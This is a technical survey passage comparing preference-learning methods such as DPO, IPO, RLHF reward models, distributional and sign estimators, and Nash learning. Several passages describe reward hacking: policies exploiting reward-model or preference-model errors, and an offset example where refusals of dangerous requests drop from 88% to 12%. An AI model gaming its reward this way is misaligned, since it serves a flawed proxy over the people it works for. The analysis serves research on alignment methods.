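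The usual training measurements did not predict the decline. For DPO and SLiC, how often the implicit reward picked the preferred answer had almost no relation to the win rate. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. Length was part of the problem, since much of the variation in implicit reward followed the length of the answer, especially in the smallest model, but penalising length did not prevent the decline.

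The implicit reward is calculated from the policy's own probabilities, so an answer it overrates is by definition one that training has already made too likely, without the policy having to search for it. Suppose DPO with β = 0.5 raises A from 33% to 64% and the bad answer D from 1% to 4.3%. Multiplying the log-ratios of these probabilities by β gives D an implicit reward 0.4 above A's. The two-step procedure produced the same policy when the reward model scored D at 1.4 and A at 1. DPO can produce it without a reward model if the updates that raise A's probability also raise D's.

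The DPO loss does little to prevent a policy from favouring answers outside the data, because it includes only answers in the data. Rafailov and colleagues point out that if two judgements of the same pair contradict each other, a policy can minimise the loss while almost always giving a third answer that nobody has judged.

They also trained a small network on a single preference between two paths through a tree of choices. Under DPO, IPO and SLiC, the network moved substantial probability to paths outside the data. A reward model fitted to the same pair would also lack information about those paths. But the KL penalty in RLHF applies to those paths too, and discourages moving much probability to them unless the reward model gives them high scores.

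### Errors that the comparisons leave uncontrolled

Monteiro Paes and colleagues trace reward hacking to the Bradley–Terry loss, which they say does not limit the size of a reward model's errors. They show that the damage from training on the wrong score depends on e^(N/λ), where N is the reward model's score for an answer minus the true utility, so halving λ squares the weight of each error.

In their example, the answers to a prompt fall into two groups, and evaluators compare answers only within each group. They might compare refusals with other refusals and helpful answers with other helpful answers. Adding M to every score in one group and subtracting M from every score in the other does not change the probability of any recorded choice.

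Suppose refusing a dangerous request has a utility of 1 and complying has a utility of 0. The reference policy does each half the time, and λ = 0.5. With the true utility as the reward, the best policy refuses 88% of the time. Adding M = 1 to the reward for complying and subtracting it from the reward for refusing gives a reward model that fits the comparisons equally well, but the resulting policy refuses only 12% of the time.

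Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that evaluators should also report how strongly they prefer an answer. Their example does not prove that this is necessary, because enough comparisons between a refusal and a compliant answer would also determine the offset if the logistic link is correct. Their claim that Bradley–Terry training captures only the order of answers holds only for error-free choices. Their warning still matters in practice because many datasets compare each pair only once and include few comparisons between different kinds of answer.

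They did not test DPO, but it has the same weakness. If the probabilities of all compliant answers are multiplied by one factor and those of all refusals by another, the log-ratio gap within each recorded pair stays the same, so the DPO loss cannot determine how often the policy should refuse.

With separate reward models, engineers can train several and average their scores. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that when n models are averaged, the gap between the policy's utility and the ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The proof assumes that the models' errors average out to zero, so it does not cover an offset that they all share.

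### What each network can express

The best policy each method can reach also depends on the networks. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods when evaluators follow the Bradley–Terry model, the data are unlimited and training always finds the optimum. A policy's score is its average utility minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward model can express the utility | Reward model cannot |
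|---|---|---|
| Policy can express the best policy | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| Policy cannot | RLHF at least as good | Either can win |

DPO performs better than RLHF with a separate reward model when the reward model is a weaker network than the policy. Shi and colleagues give OpenAI's InstructGPT as an example of unequal sizes, with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and a policy of 175 billion. When neither network is adequate but both can express exactly the same rewards, the two methods perform equally well.

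In an example from Gopalan and colleagues, the policy gives three answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The example shows why RLHF does better when the policy is too limited but the reward model is not. Let the answers' utilities be 1, 2 and 0, with a uniform reference policy and β = 1. The last column of the table gives the average utility minus the KL penalty.

| Method | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Average utility | After penalty |
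|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RLHF with an accurate reward model | 9% | 67% | 24% | 1.42 | 1.15 |
| DPO, all pairs compared equally often | 21% | 48% | 31% | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| DPO, 80% of comparisons between the first and third | 44% | 24% | 32% | 0.91 | 0.88 |

In the last row, the other two pairs receive 10% of the comparisons each. RLHF selects the achievable policy with the best balance of utility and divergence, while DPO selects the one that best predicts the evaluator's choices. When most comparisons are between the first and third answers, DPO's fit depends mainly on predicting that the first will win. This policy can raise the first answer's probability only by making the second, which is the best, less likely relative to the third. The result is worse than no training. An accurate reward model would lead to the same policy whichever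 pairs the evaluators saw more often.

Shi and colleagues also find a gap between the two methods when both networks are adequate but data are limited. In their task, only k of d features affect the utility. With n comparisons, a reward model restricted to a few features can reach an error of about k log d/n, while DPO's error is at least of order d/n. With 10,000 features, 10 of them relevant, DPO would need roughly a hundred times as many comparisons, ignoring constants. DPO cannot exploit the sparsity in the same way because a reward that depends on few features does not generally produce a policy with few non-zero parameters.

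This comparison uses the most favourable estimator for the reward model, which directly limits the number of features. For a common alternative that penalises large weights, the guaranteed error is √(k log d/n), which falls more slowly as data accumulate. The example proves that a large gap can exist, but not how often real utilities are simple enough to produce it.

### Why two steps can beat one

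A reward model fitted to comparisons cannot contain more information about the evaluators than the comparisons do, and using it to label new answers adds none. Swamy and colleagues prove that if the policy and the reward model can express the same rewards, and training finds the optimum, then training the policy directly on the comparisons gives the same policy as fitting a reward model first, regardless of the amount of data. With a reference policy, the proof also requires that the network can express the best policy.

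Their experiments gave a different result. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO for both the offline and online versions so that a difference between algorithms could not affect the outcome. The offline version trained directly on human comparisons. For the online version, they first fitted a reward model to the same comparisons. They then sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the policy and ran DPO with the highest-scoring summary as the winner and the lowest-scoring as the loser.

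GPT-4o clearly preferred the online policy's summaries, although both versions started from the same model and took the same number of training steps. A round of online training also improved a policy that had already been through offline DPO, without any new human judgements. Swamy and colleagues then tested several explanations:

- Extra samples might make the optimisation easier. They nearly tripled the number of prompts used for online training, and the win rate barely changed.
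- The online version might stay closer to the reference policy. Both versions used the same form of regularisation, so this could not explain the whole gap.
- Reward models might make better use of varied data. They replaced the dataset with summaries from a single model, labelled by GPT-4o, and online training still improved on the offline DPO policy.
- Reward models might generalise better. The results supported this, but did not explain why it should be so when the networks and data were the same.

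To test the last explanation, Swamy and colleagues compared three reward models built on the same network. The first gave a whole summary one score, the second added up the log-probabilities of its tokens, and the third was DPO's implicit reward. On new human comparisons, the whole-summary model predicted the choices best and the implicit reward worst. The order was the same when each model was used to pick the best of many new summaries. They also cite earlier evidence that implicit rewards are less reliable on unfamiliar answers.

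A reward written as a sum over tokens can still match the evaluator's utility, but the utility seems harder to learn in this form. A model that scores the whole summary can assess at the end whether the main point is missing, while a token-based model has to express the same judgement through next-token probabilities that also define a complete policy for writing summaries.

Swamy and colleagues' preferred explanation is a generation–verification gap, meaning that recognising a good output is simpler than producing one. In a maze, a reward model only has to learn that reaching the exit without crossing a wall is good, whereas a policy has to learn which way to turn at every junction. If training tends to find simple reward models from limited data, the policy training that follows only has to search the policies that are best for some simple reward, a much smaller set than DPO searches.

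They offer some indirect support for this explanation. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better, so judging summaries may be fairly simple. They present the explanation as the one with the least evidence against it. If it is correct, the advantage of two-step training should shrink when judging an answer is as hard as writing it.

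In each of the language-model experiments above, another model judged the results.

| Experiment | Source of the comparisons | Judge of the final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Gold reward model | The same gold reward model |
| Rafailov and colleagues, 2024 | People | GPT-4 |
| Swamy and colleagues | People, or GPT-4o in one test | GPT-4o |
| Monteiro Paes and colleagues | Existing preference datasets | The reward model used in training |

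The evidence that direct methods decline, and that a reward model can improve on them, comes from experiments that began with human comparisons but used an AI model to judge the results. Reward models did not show the same advantage in Zhang and Ying's robot simulations, which used simulated evaluators. There, online DPO earned much higher returns than training a reward model and then applying reinforcement learning.

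### Reusing a reward model

A trained reward model can score any new answer, though this takes some computing time. Engineers can use it to train a different policy, filter data or choose among answers while a system is running. In Monteiro Paes and colleagues' safety task, best-of-n sampling raised the average reward by 2.72, close to the limit of 2.76 and well above the gain from the best reinforcement learning runs. The method needed no further training of the policy, but the researchers sampled up to 10,000 answers per prompt.

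With a direct method, engineers can reuse the stored comparisons to train another policy, but to rate new answers they need either fresh comparisons or the implicit reward. Swamy and colleagues found that a DPO policy could improve its results by using its implicit reward to choose among its own answers. An ordinary reward model ranked the same answers much more accurately.

A separate reward is also useful when objectives change. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) asks whether algorithms that predict a yes-or-no outcome should be trained on a user's priorities or have those priorities applied to their finished predictions. Suppose a false alarm causes a loss of c₁ and a missed case causes a loss of c₀. The user should act when the predicted probability exceeds c₁/(c₁ + c₀), which is 50% if the two errors are equally bad and 20% if a missed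 case is four times as bad. If the probabilities are accurate, the user can change this threshold at any time. Training for one user's priorities can blur the difference between cases that another user needs to tell apart.

Gans proves that, under certain conditions, applying priorities after training is at least as good for every user as building them in. Building them in can be better when users find it too hard to turn probabilities into decisions. By analogy, an engineer with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety can change their relative weights when choosing among sampled answers. A policy trained with either DPO or RLHF has one balance built in. The rescaling step in Kallus's method can change how far a policy moves from the reference policy, but not how it weighs helpfulness against safety.

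Reuse depends on the reward being right for prompts outside the training data. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, ask when this is possible if every answer is either acceptable or unacceptable. The learner sees a sample of prompts, each with several labeled answers from the reference policy, and must then pick an acceptable answer from a new set. Hanneke and colleagues prove that it can learn to do this reliably from a finite sample exactly when the class of possible rewards has a finite alignment dimension.

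The alignment dimension of a reward class is the largest d for which the class shatters some set of d pairs of answers, where both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt. The class shatters the pairs if, for each of the 2^d ways to choose one answer from every pair, some reward in the class accepts all the chosen answers and rejects all the others.

If each possible reward accepts answers up to some maximum length, the dimension is zero, because no such reward accepts the longer of two answers and rejects the shorter. Adding rewards that set a minimum length raises the dimension to one. If any pattern of acceptable answers is possible and there are infinitely many prompts, the dimension is infinite, because knowing the labels for one prompt doesn't help predict the labels for another.

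The reference policy must also produce acceptable answers often enough. If each sample is acceptable with probability at least γ, then (1/γ) log(1/ε) samples are enough to include an acceptable answer with probability at least 1 − ε. For a policy that succeeds 20% of the time, 24 samples give at least a 99% chance of including one.

Hanneke and colleagues' method learns to compare two answers and then runs a tournament among the candidates, so it does not need a numerical score. But it learns from labels on every answer, which contain more information than a choice between two. The theory also assumes that the labels are error-free and that the true reward is in the class. For a neural network with a billion 16-bit parameters, the number of possible settings limits the dimension to 16 billion, which is far too large to guarantee good results from a realistic dataset.

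### Fresh comparisons and better losses

Some of DPO's weaknesses come from training on fixed data, and evaluators can reduce them by judging new answers during training. Shi and colleagues analyse PILAF, a rule for sampling the pairs of answers to be judged. Some pairs contain two answers from the current policy. The rest contain one answer from a version of the policy pushed further from the reference policy and one from a version pulled back towards it. If the implicit reward is already close to the true utility, the loss on these pairs closely approximates the objective that RLHF maximises. The approximation can fail when the implicit reward is far from the true utility or the utilities vary widely.

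Fresh comparisons do not always make DPO as good as RLHF. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which the policy network is too limited and online DPO with PILAF does no better than ordinary DPO, while RLHF finds the best achievable policy. When the policy and reward networks have the same limitations, however, online DPO can outperform both RLHF and ordinary DPO. Online training also needs a source of new judgements. Swamy and colleagues' successful online version took them from a reward model, so it does not show that engineers can do without one.

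Changing the loss can fix specific problems. IPO limits the effect of near-certain preferences. SPO drops the assumption of a logistic link, but its guarantees still require a network that can express the best policy. Training can also sample answers from the policy and add an explicit KL penalty to the DPO loss. Swamy and colleagues cite studies in which this narrowed the gap to online methods but did not close it.

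Methods such as Sign-SZPO avoid the problem of limited policy networks by comparing only policies that the network can produce, so the policy's probabilities never have to predict the evaluator's choices. But these methods need many more fresh comparisons.

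## When evaluators do not share one utility

Preference datasets usually pool the choices of many people, and the methods described so far fit one utility to the whole pool. Suppose 60% of evaluators give answer A a utility of 3 and answer B a utility of 0, while the other 40% give A 0 and B 6. B has the higher average utility, 2.4 against 1.8. But under logistic noise, the first group picks A in 95% of comparisons and the second group almost never picks it, so A wins 57% of the pooled votes. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes gives A a utility 0.29 higher than B's, and a policy trained on them moves towards A.

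### Why strong preferences count for little

The second group cares twice as much about the choice as the first, but its votes barely reflect this. With a gap of 3, evaluators already pick the answer they prefer 95% of the time, so the logistic curve has flattened, or saturated, and a gap of 6 can add less than five percentage points. With a linear link, F(d) = 1/2 + d/12, doubling the gap would double its effect on the votes, and B would win 55% of them.

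*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which an option wins a majority of votes however much worse it is for a minority. The option's utility is higher than the alternative's by 1 for 70% of people and lower by M for the other 30%. The first group votes for the option 73% of the time, so it gets at least 0.7 × 73% = 51% of all votes, whatever the value of M.

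They also work out how much each person influences a logistic fit. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of features and that the differences in features between compared answers follow a normal distribution. The fitted utility is then proportional to a weighted average of everyone's utilities. Each person's weight is proportional to the average of p(1 − p) over comparisons, where p is that person's chance of picking the first answer. The value of p(1 − p) is 0.25 when someone is undecided and about 0.05 when they are 95% sure.

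Under the assumptions of Aouad and colleagues, the factor shrinks in inverse proportion to the strength of a person's preferences, so that person's total influence levels off as their preferences get stronger. Someone who typically sees a utility gap of 10 between two answers has about 1.9 times the influence of someone who typically sees a gap of 1. Aouad and colleagues therefore overstate the effect when they conclude that the fit ignores the people who care most.

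It is not obvious that strong preferences should count for more. These models measure each person's utility relative to that person's own noise, so they can't distinguish someone who cares intensely from someone who is very consistent about trivial things.

### Pooled choices rank options by Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an evaluator's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the evaluator's identity or the instructions they were following. In the paper's example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly high-income students, who would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which spares the majority a small inconvenience but seriously harms the students who need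 the money.

They prove that with hidden context, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by their Borda count, a score long used in voting theory. For n options,

BC(a) = (1/n) Σ P(a preferred to b)

where the sum runs over every option b, and a counts as beating itself half the time. The Borda count is therefore an option's average win rate across the whole pool of evaluators. When evaluators compare all pairs equally often, the result follows in three steps:

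1. At the maximum of the likelihood, each option's expected and actual wins are equal, so the fitted scores û satisfy Σ σ(û(a) − û(c)) = Σ P(a preferred to c), with both sums over all options c.
2. Define S(t) = Σ σ(t − û(c)). The left-hand side is S(û(a)). The function S is the same for every option, and it increases with t.
3. The right-hand side is n times the Borda count of a. An option with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher fitted score.

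The Borda count follows the majority when there are only two options, but it can overrule a majority when there are three or more. Suppose A beats B in 51% of votes and C in 55%, while B beats C in 90%. A wins both of its contests, but B has the higher Borda count, 0.63 against 0.52. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fit can rank two options in the wrong order even if, in every pair, most votes go to the option with the higher average utility. They also show that the order is right if people's deviations from the average utility are independent across options and follow the same well-behaved distribution for each one. Another known weakness of the Borda count is that voters can gain by misreporting their preferences, for example by ranking their favourite's main rival last.

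Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) point out in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that DPO's implicit reward ranks answers by Borda count, and that IPO maximises the Borda count explicitly. They show that this can favour answers that nobody likes much. Suppose a third of evaluators give long summaries a utility of 4, medium ones 1 and short ones 0. Another third give short summaries 4, medium ones 1 and long ones 0. The rest give medium summaries 1 and the others 0. Long and short summaries both average 1.33 and medium ones only 1, but medium summaries win 50.3% of their comparisons with either alternative, because two of the three groups prefer them each time by a margin of 1.

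The ranking also depends, as IPO's does, on which answers evaluators see. Suppose there are two equal-sized groups of evaluators. One group gives three answers utilities of 6, 1 and 4, and the other gives them 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average utility. It also has the highest Borda count if the third answer makes up 2% of the answers shown and the other two appear equally often. If the third answer's share rises to 4%, the first answer has the highest Borda count instead.

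Shirali and colleagues estimated utilities from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions to find out how often such reversals are possible. Changing the mix of options compared could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top-ranked option for 136. The estimates depend on an assumed choice model, and survey options differ from chatbot answers, so the figures show only that the problem does not require contrived preferences.

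Pooling preserves any preference that all evaluators share. If all evaluators prefer a to b and none makes mistakes, then anyone who picks b over a third option would also pick a over it, so a has the higher Borda count. Lin and Brown (2026) use this in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* to show that a reward model fitted to people with different goals still scores every safe trajectory above every unsafe one, provided they all dislike unsafe behaviour enough.

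Once one group supplies a large enough share of the data, the fitted reward provably ranks all trajectories exactly as that group does. In simulations where the majority contributed ten times as much data as the others, the reward model still separated safe from unsafe behaviour but assigned too much reward to the majority's goal.

### Fitting a distribution of utilities

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible utilities instead of a single score. In one version, the network outputs a mean m and a spread s for each answer, and the probability that a beats b is

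Φ((m(a) − m(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²))

The first version is Thurstone's formula with the correlation set to zero and a separate spread for each answer. The spread represents disagreement caused by hidden context, so it does not shrink to zero as data accumulate. The second version distributes probability over a fixed set of utility values.

They tested the method on a public dataset of conversations with an AI assistant. Evaluators had chosen the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful answer in the other half, but the reward models' training data did not indicate which criterion applied to each comparison. Using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to elicit harmful answers from a model, they counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. The cautious versions in the table rank answers by the first percentile of their utility distribution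 instead of the mean.

| Reward model trained on both halves | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed utility values | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed utility values, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement comes entirely from the cautious ranking, because both distributional models did worse than the ordinary one when they ranked answers by the mean. Suppose a harmful answer has a mean of 1 and a spread of 2, while a refusal has a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 0.5. The cautious ranking puts the refusal first despite its lower mean, because its first percentile is −0.7 and the harmful answer's is −3.7.

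The distributional models also showed the conflict between the two kinds of label. In the version with a mean and spread, the answer itself explained 53% of the variation in utility when the model was trained on both halves, compared with 89% for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues measured only the reward models' preferences and did not train a chatbot with them.

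### What anonymous votes cannot reveal

In the opening example, A gets 57% of the votes even though B is better on average. A would get the same share if everyone put A 0.29 above B, in which case A would be better on average. The votes follow the same distribution in both populations, so no algorithm can determine from them which answer to favour. Shirali and colleagues prove that this problem arises for any continuous link function with at least two options and two types of evaluator.

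They also defend the average as the right target for a single policy. Comparisons determine each type's utility only up to a constant, so a rule such as maximising the utility of the worst-off type would depend on constants that no data can determine. They prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of the types' utilities avoid this problem, and equal weight per person is the natural choice. They acknowledge that a policymaker might still want to give disadvantaged groups more weight.

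It helps to know which judgments came from the same person. If everyone were alike and chose A 57% of the time, someone who judged the same pair twice, independently, would pick A both times in 33% of cases. In the divided population, the figure is 54%, because most people choose consistently. Shirali and colleagues use this kind of agreement to estimate how much utility gaps vary between people, then add a correction to the DPO loss. Their method trains a model on different pairs judged by the same person, so nobody has to repeat a comparison.

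The correction comes from approximating the link with a curve around the average gap, so it works well only when people's gaps are fairly close together. In the opening example, where the gaps are 3 and −6, the corrected formula would predict that A wins practically every comparison.

Unanimous votes are enough to recover the average utility gap between options a and b exactly, provided that one evaluator of each type judges every pair, all types are equally common, and all evaluators follow the Bradley–Terry model. The odds that one evaluator picks a over b are then e^d, where d is that evaluator's utility gap. Multiplying these odds across evaluators gives the odds of a unanimous vote for a against a unanimous vote for b, which equal e to the power of the sum of the gaps. The average gap is the logarithm of those odds divided by the number of evaluators.

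But unanimous votes can be rare. In the opening example, a representative panel of five has three evaluators with a gap of 3 in A's favour and two with a gap of 6 in B's. The gaps add up to −3, so unanimous votes for B are about 20 times as common as unanimous votes for A, which correctly shows that B is better on average. However, only about one panel in 9,000 is unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, every direct loss that is guaranteed to find the right policy must discard the votes of all panels that are not unanimous.

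Shirali and colleagues tested the unanimous-vote loss by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on choices from three simulated types who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The share of test pairs on which the policy's implicit reward agreed with the average utility rose from 67.4% with ordinary DPO to 71.7%. With separate reward models, the share rose from 89.6% to 93.9%. The simulation redrew the evaluators' choices for each pair until they agreed, so these gains do not account for the extra votes that must be collected and discarded. To avoid this waste, they suggest training one reward model per type and averaging the scores. This requires knowing each evaluator's type and brings back the separate reward models that direct methods were meant to remove.

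### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues keep the votes anonymous and instead restrict how people may differ. They assume that utilities are symmetric around the average, so if one person's utility gap between two options (the first minus the second) is 2 above the average gap, another person's is 2 below it. If the average gap is zero, these deviations cancel and the vote is even. Raising the average gap raises everyone's chance of picking the first option, so the majority always favours the option with the higher average utility.

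The sign estimator picks the utility that correctly predicts the winner of the most comparisons, as Manski's 1975 method does. It ignores the size of the predicted gap between two options, so it does not fit the saturated win rates that mislead a logistic model. When utility is a weighted sum of features, the error in the direction of the weights shrinks in proportion to one over the cube root of the number of comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors. For populations this varied, the best earlier methods became much slower as the number of features grew.

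The symmetry condition excludes the opening example because the gaps there are not symmetric around their average of −0.6: 60% of people have a gap 3.6 above it, and the rest have a gap 5.4 below it. The majority favours A, so the sign estimator ranks A higher, even though the average gap favours B.

Finding the exact minimum is computationally infeasible in general, so the practical version replaces the count of wrong predictions with a smooth curve that becomes steeper during training. Minimising a logistic loss instead, the usual shortcut, would restore the bias.

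Aouad and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini summaries of survey answers from 200 real people and asked how likely each person would be to prefer one answer to another, for 43,834 pairs. They fitted a utility to each simulated person and drew choices from these utilities, without imposing symmetry. With 200,000 comparisons, the angle between the estimated and true average utility was 63° with a logistic fit and 41° with the sign estimator. The estimate disagreed with the true average on about 13% of pairs with the logistic fit and under 8% with the sign estimator. The sign estimator also did better than a method that used people's identities to sort them into two, three or five groups. The simulated people were based on a language model's predictions about survey respondents, and how closely real evaluators come to symmetry has yet to be tested.

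### How far the outcome can fall short

Without a condition such as symmetry, the best one can do is limit the loss in average utility. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this loss by distortion, the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method achieves, in the worst case over populations. They scale every utility to lie between 0 and 1 and assume that each person follows a Bradley–Terry model, choosing a over b with probability σ(k · gap), where σ is the logistic function and the gap is a's utility minus b's. A larger k makes choices more sensitive to the gap.

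If each person makes one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

which is close to k/2 when k is large. This is the slope of the logistic curve at zero divided by its average slope up to a gap of 1, so it measures how much the curve saturates.

The proof constructs a population in which every pairwise vote is tied. Let k = 5, and suppose 20% of people give option a a utility of 1 and every other option 0, while 80% give a 0 and every other option 0.1. The minority almost always picks a, and the majority picks the other option slightly more often than a, so a wins half of its comparisons. All other pairs are also tied. Option a has an average utility of 0.20 and the others 0.08, but this difference can't be detected from the votes.

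RLHF's distortion can exceed this floor. Without a KL limit, training moves all the probability to the option with the highest Borda count, and the only guarantee is that the distortion stays below the square of the floor. DPO has the same distortion in this analysis.

| k | Floor for any method | Upper limit for RLHF and DPO, no KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25 |

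The true worst case for RLHF lies between the two columns, and Gölz and colleagues show that it is at least about k when k is large.

A KL limit can make the result far worse. Let k = 10, and suppose two people in 10,000 assign utilities of 0 to a, 1 to b and 0 to c, while everyone else assigns 0.1, 0 and 1. Both a and b nearly always lose to c, but b wins slightly more often because its few supporters nearly always choose it. If almost every comparison involves c, the fitted reward ranks b above a. Suppose also that the reference policy almost never produces c and splits its answers between a and b. The KL limit then stops training from making c common, so training favours b, whose average utility is 0.0002, over a, whose average is 0.1.

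In this construction, distortion grows exponentially with k. The construction requires a severe mismatch, with c appearing more than 21,000 times as often as a or b in the comparisons. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared answers come from the reference policy, which is closer to normal practice.

### Majority cycles

The pooled votes so far have been consistent with some ranking, but with three evaluators they may not be. Suppose the first ranks three answers, from best to worst, as A, B, C; the second as B, C, A; and the third as C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No utility can represent these majority preferences, even though each evaluator's own preferences are consistent.

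The example also shows that symmetry in each answer's utilities is not enough to make majority preferences match average utilities. If each evaluator gives utilities of 1, 0 and −1 to their first, second and third choices, every answer has the same average and its utilities are symmetric around that average, yet the majority prefers A to B. Aouad and colleagues' general condition requires symmetry only for each option separately, but their proof relies on symmetry in the utility gap between two options.

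As with a single evaluator's cycle, a Bradley–Terry fit gives the three answers equal scores, and small changes in the population determine which answer scores highest. If the three groups make up 34%, 33% and 33% of evaluators, A has the highest Borda count, and a policy trained with a negligible KL penalty always answers A. If the shares are 33%, 34% and 33%, the policy always answers B.

### Nash learning from human feedback

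Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, drop the utility and look for a policy that no other policy beats on average. Let P(π ≻ π′) be the probability that an evaluator prefers an answer from π to an answer from π′. The target is the policy that maximises its win rate against its strongest opponent:

π\* = argmax over π of the minimum over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

This is a game between two policies, and π\* is its Nash equilibrium, so neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. In voting theory, the same solution is called a maximal lottery. For the three rotated rankings, π\* gives each answer a third of the time. A policy that always answers A would lose to C in two comparisons out of three, but the mixed policy ties with every opponent. If the groups make up 34%, 33% and 33%, the probabilities change only slightly, to 34% for A, 32% for B and 34%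 for C. Munos and colleagues argue from a similar example that a mixed policy reflects a diverse population better than one that picks a single group's favourite.

Nash learning first trains a preference model, which takes a prompt and two answers and outputs the probability that the first is better. With enough data and a flexible enough network, that probability does not depend on which pairs the engineer collected, but a reward model's scores do. Nash learning then trains against an opponent that adapts, whereas IPO maximises the win rate against a fixed opponent. The result of Nash learning therefore does not depend on an arbitrary choice of opponent.

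In practice, both players also pay a KL penalty with weight τ, which makes the equilibrium unique. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, repeats three steps:

1. Form an opponent by blending the current policy with the reference policy, multiplying powers of their probabilities.
2. Estimate how often each answer would beat the opponent's answers.
3. Start from the opponent's probabilities, raise those of answers with high win rates, and use the result as the next policy.

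After T rounds, the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the current policy is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). The blending matters because simpler methods can circle around the equilibrium, so that only the average of all past policies approaches it, and storing that many language models would be impractical. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* proves the rate for policies whose probabilities can be adjusted freely, but not for the neural network version. Later papers, including *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) for language models and *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) for diffusion models, develop other algorithms for the same kind of game.

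Gölz and colleagues provide the strongest theoretical argument for Nash learning. Its distortion equals the floor in the table above, whatever pairs evaluators compared and however tight the KL limit, because its policy wins at least half the time against every allowed opponent, including the policy with the highest average utility. The logistic curve lies between two straight lines, so this win rate implies a minimum average utility.

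This guarantee does not restore the lost information about how much people care. In the opening example, A beats B in 57% of votes, so Nash learning without a penalty always chooses A. In Shirali and colleagues' example, it always produces medium-length summaries because they beat both alternatives.

The method also takes more computation. Every training step needs answers from an opponent as well as from the policy, and a preference model compares pairs of answers instead of scoring each one. Comparing 100 answers with one another takes 4,950 judgements, while a reward model would need 100 scores. The learned preference model can still be wrong about unfamiliar answers, and a policy can exploit its errors, just as it can exploit a reward model's.

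Munos and colleagues tested several versions on summarising text, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The best version trained against an opponent that was mostly the current policy, with a small share of the reference policy. It beat an RLHF policy in 59.8% of comparisons and a policy trained only against the reference policy in 83.7%. They warn that the comparison with RLHF is not fair, because the two methods used different learned models and they did not tune the settings carefully.

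### Are cycles common enough to matter?

Kaufmann and colleagues consider cycles in human feedback quite possible, and *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* cites a 1954 paper by May for the claim that human preferences are not always transitive. Munos and colleagues treat individual consistency as a long-standing research question, and note that crowds can produce cycles even if every individual is consistent.

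Majority cycles among three options are uncommon even when evaluators disagree completely. If each evaluator holds one of the six possible rankings at random, cycles occur in 5.6% of three-person panels and about 8.8% of very large crowds, where every vote is also close to a tie. The chance that no option beats all the others grows with the number of options, and a language model has a vast number of possible answers.

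The available aggregate results suggest that cycles are mild. In the Chatbot Arena votes discussed earlier, contests between unrelated models followed a single scale almost exactly, so strong cycles between them are unlikely. Munos and colleagues' results do contain a cycle. With PaLM 2 as the judge, the RLHF policy beat a policy trained by playing against itself, which beat an average of policies from another Nash method, which in turn beat the RLHF policy. Each won only about 51% of the time, so the cycle could be noise.

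Both sets of results average over many prompts, so strong cycles on individual prompts could cancel out. Measuring how often cycles occur on single prompts, separately for people and for model judges, would give better evidence. If typical cycles are as weak as the one in the summarisation test, a policy that ignores them loses to its strongest rival only 51% of the time. In that case, protection against unrepresentative comparisons is a better reason to use Nash learning than the cycles are.

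## When judgements differ from the utility in systematic ways

Evaluators can agree with one another and still share a mistake. Suppose a short answer has a utility of 1 and a long one 0.7, but every evaluator overrates long answers by 0.5. They then choose as if the utilities were 1 and 1.2, so the long answer wins 55% of comparisons instead of 43%. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to 100 comparisons would estimate the long answer's utility to be about 0.2 higher, with a standard error of 0.2. With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error drops to 0.02, and the researcher becomes almost certain of the wrong order.

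### Bias and noise

More data averages out noise in individual judgements, but not a bias that always points the same way. The comparisons also don't reveal the bias. If judges favour longer answers, for example, their choices can still fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, with no cycles or evidence of a wrong link function, because utility plus a bonus for length is itself a utility function.

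Reward models tolerate a lot of random noise in their training labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained them on graded preferences and replaced some of the labels with random ones. Accuracy on a standard benchmark was 80% with a quarter of the labels random and still 72% with three quarters random. It fell to 53%, close to chance, only when every label was random.

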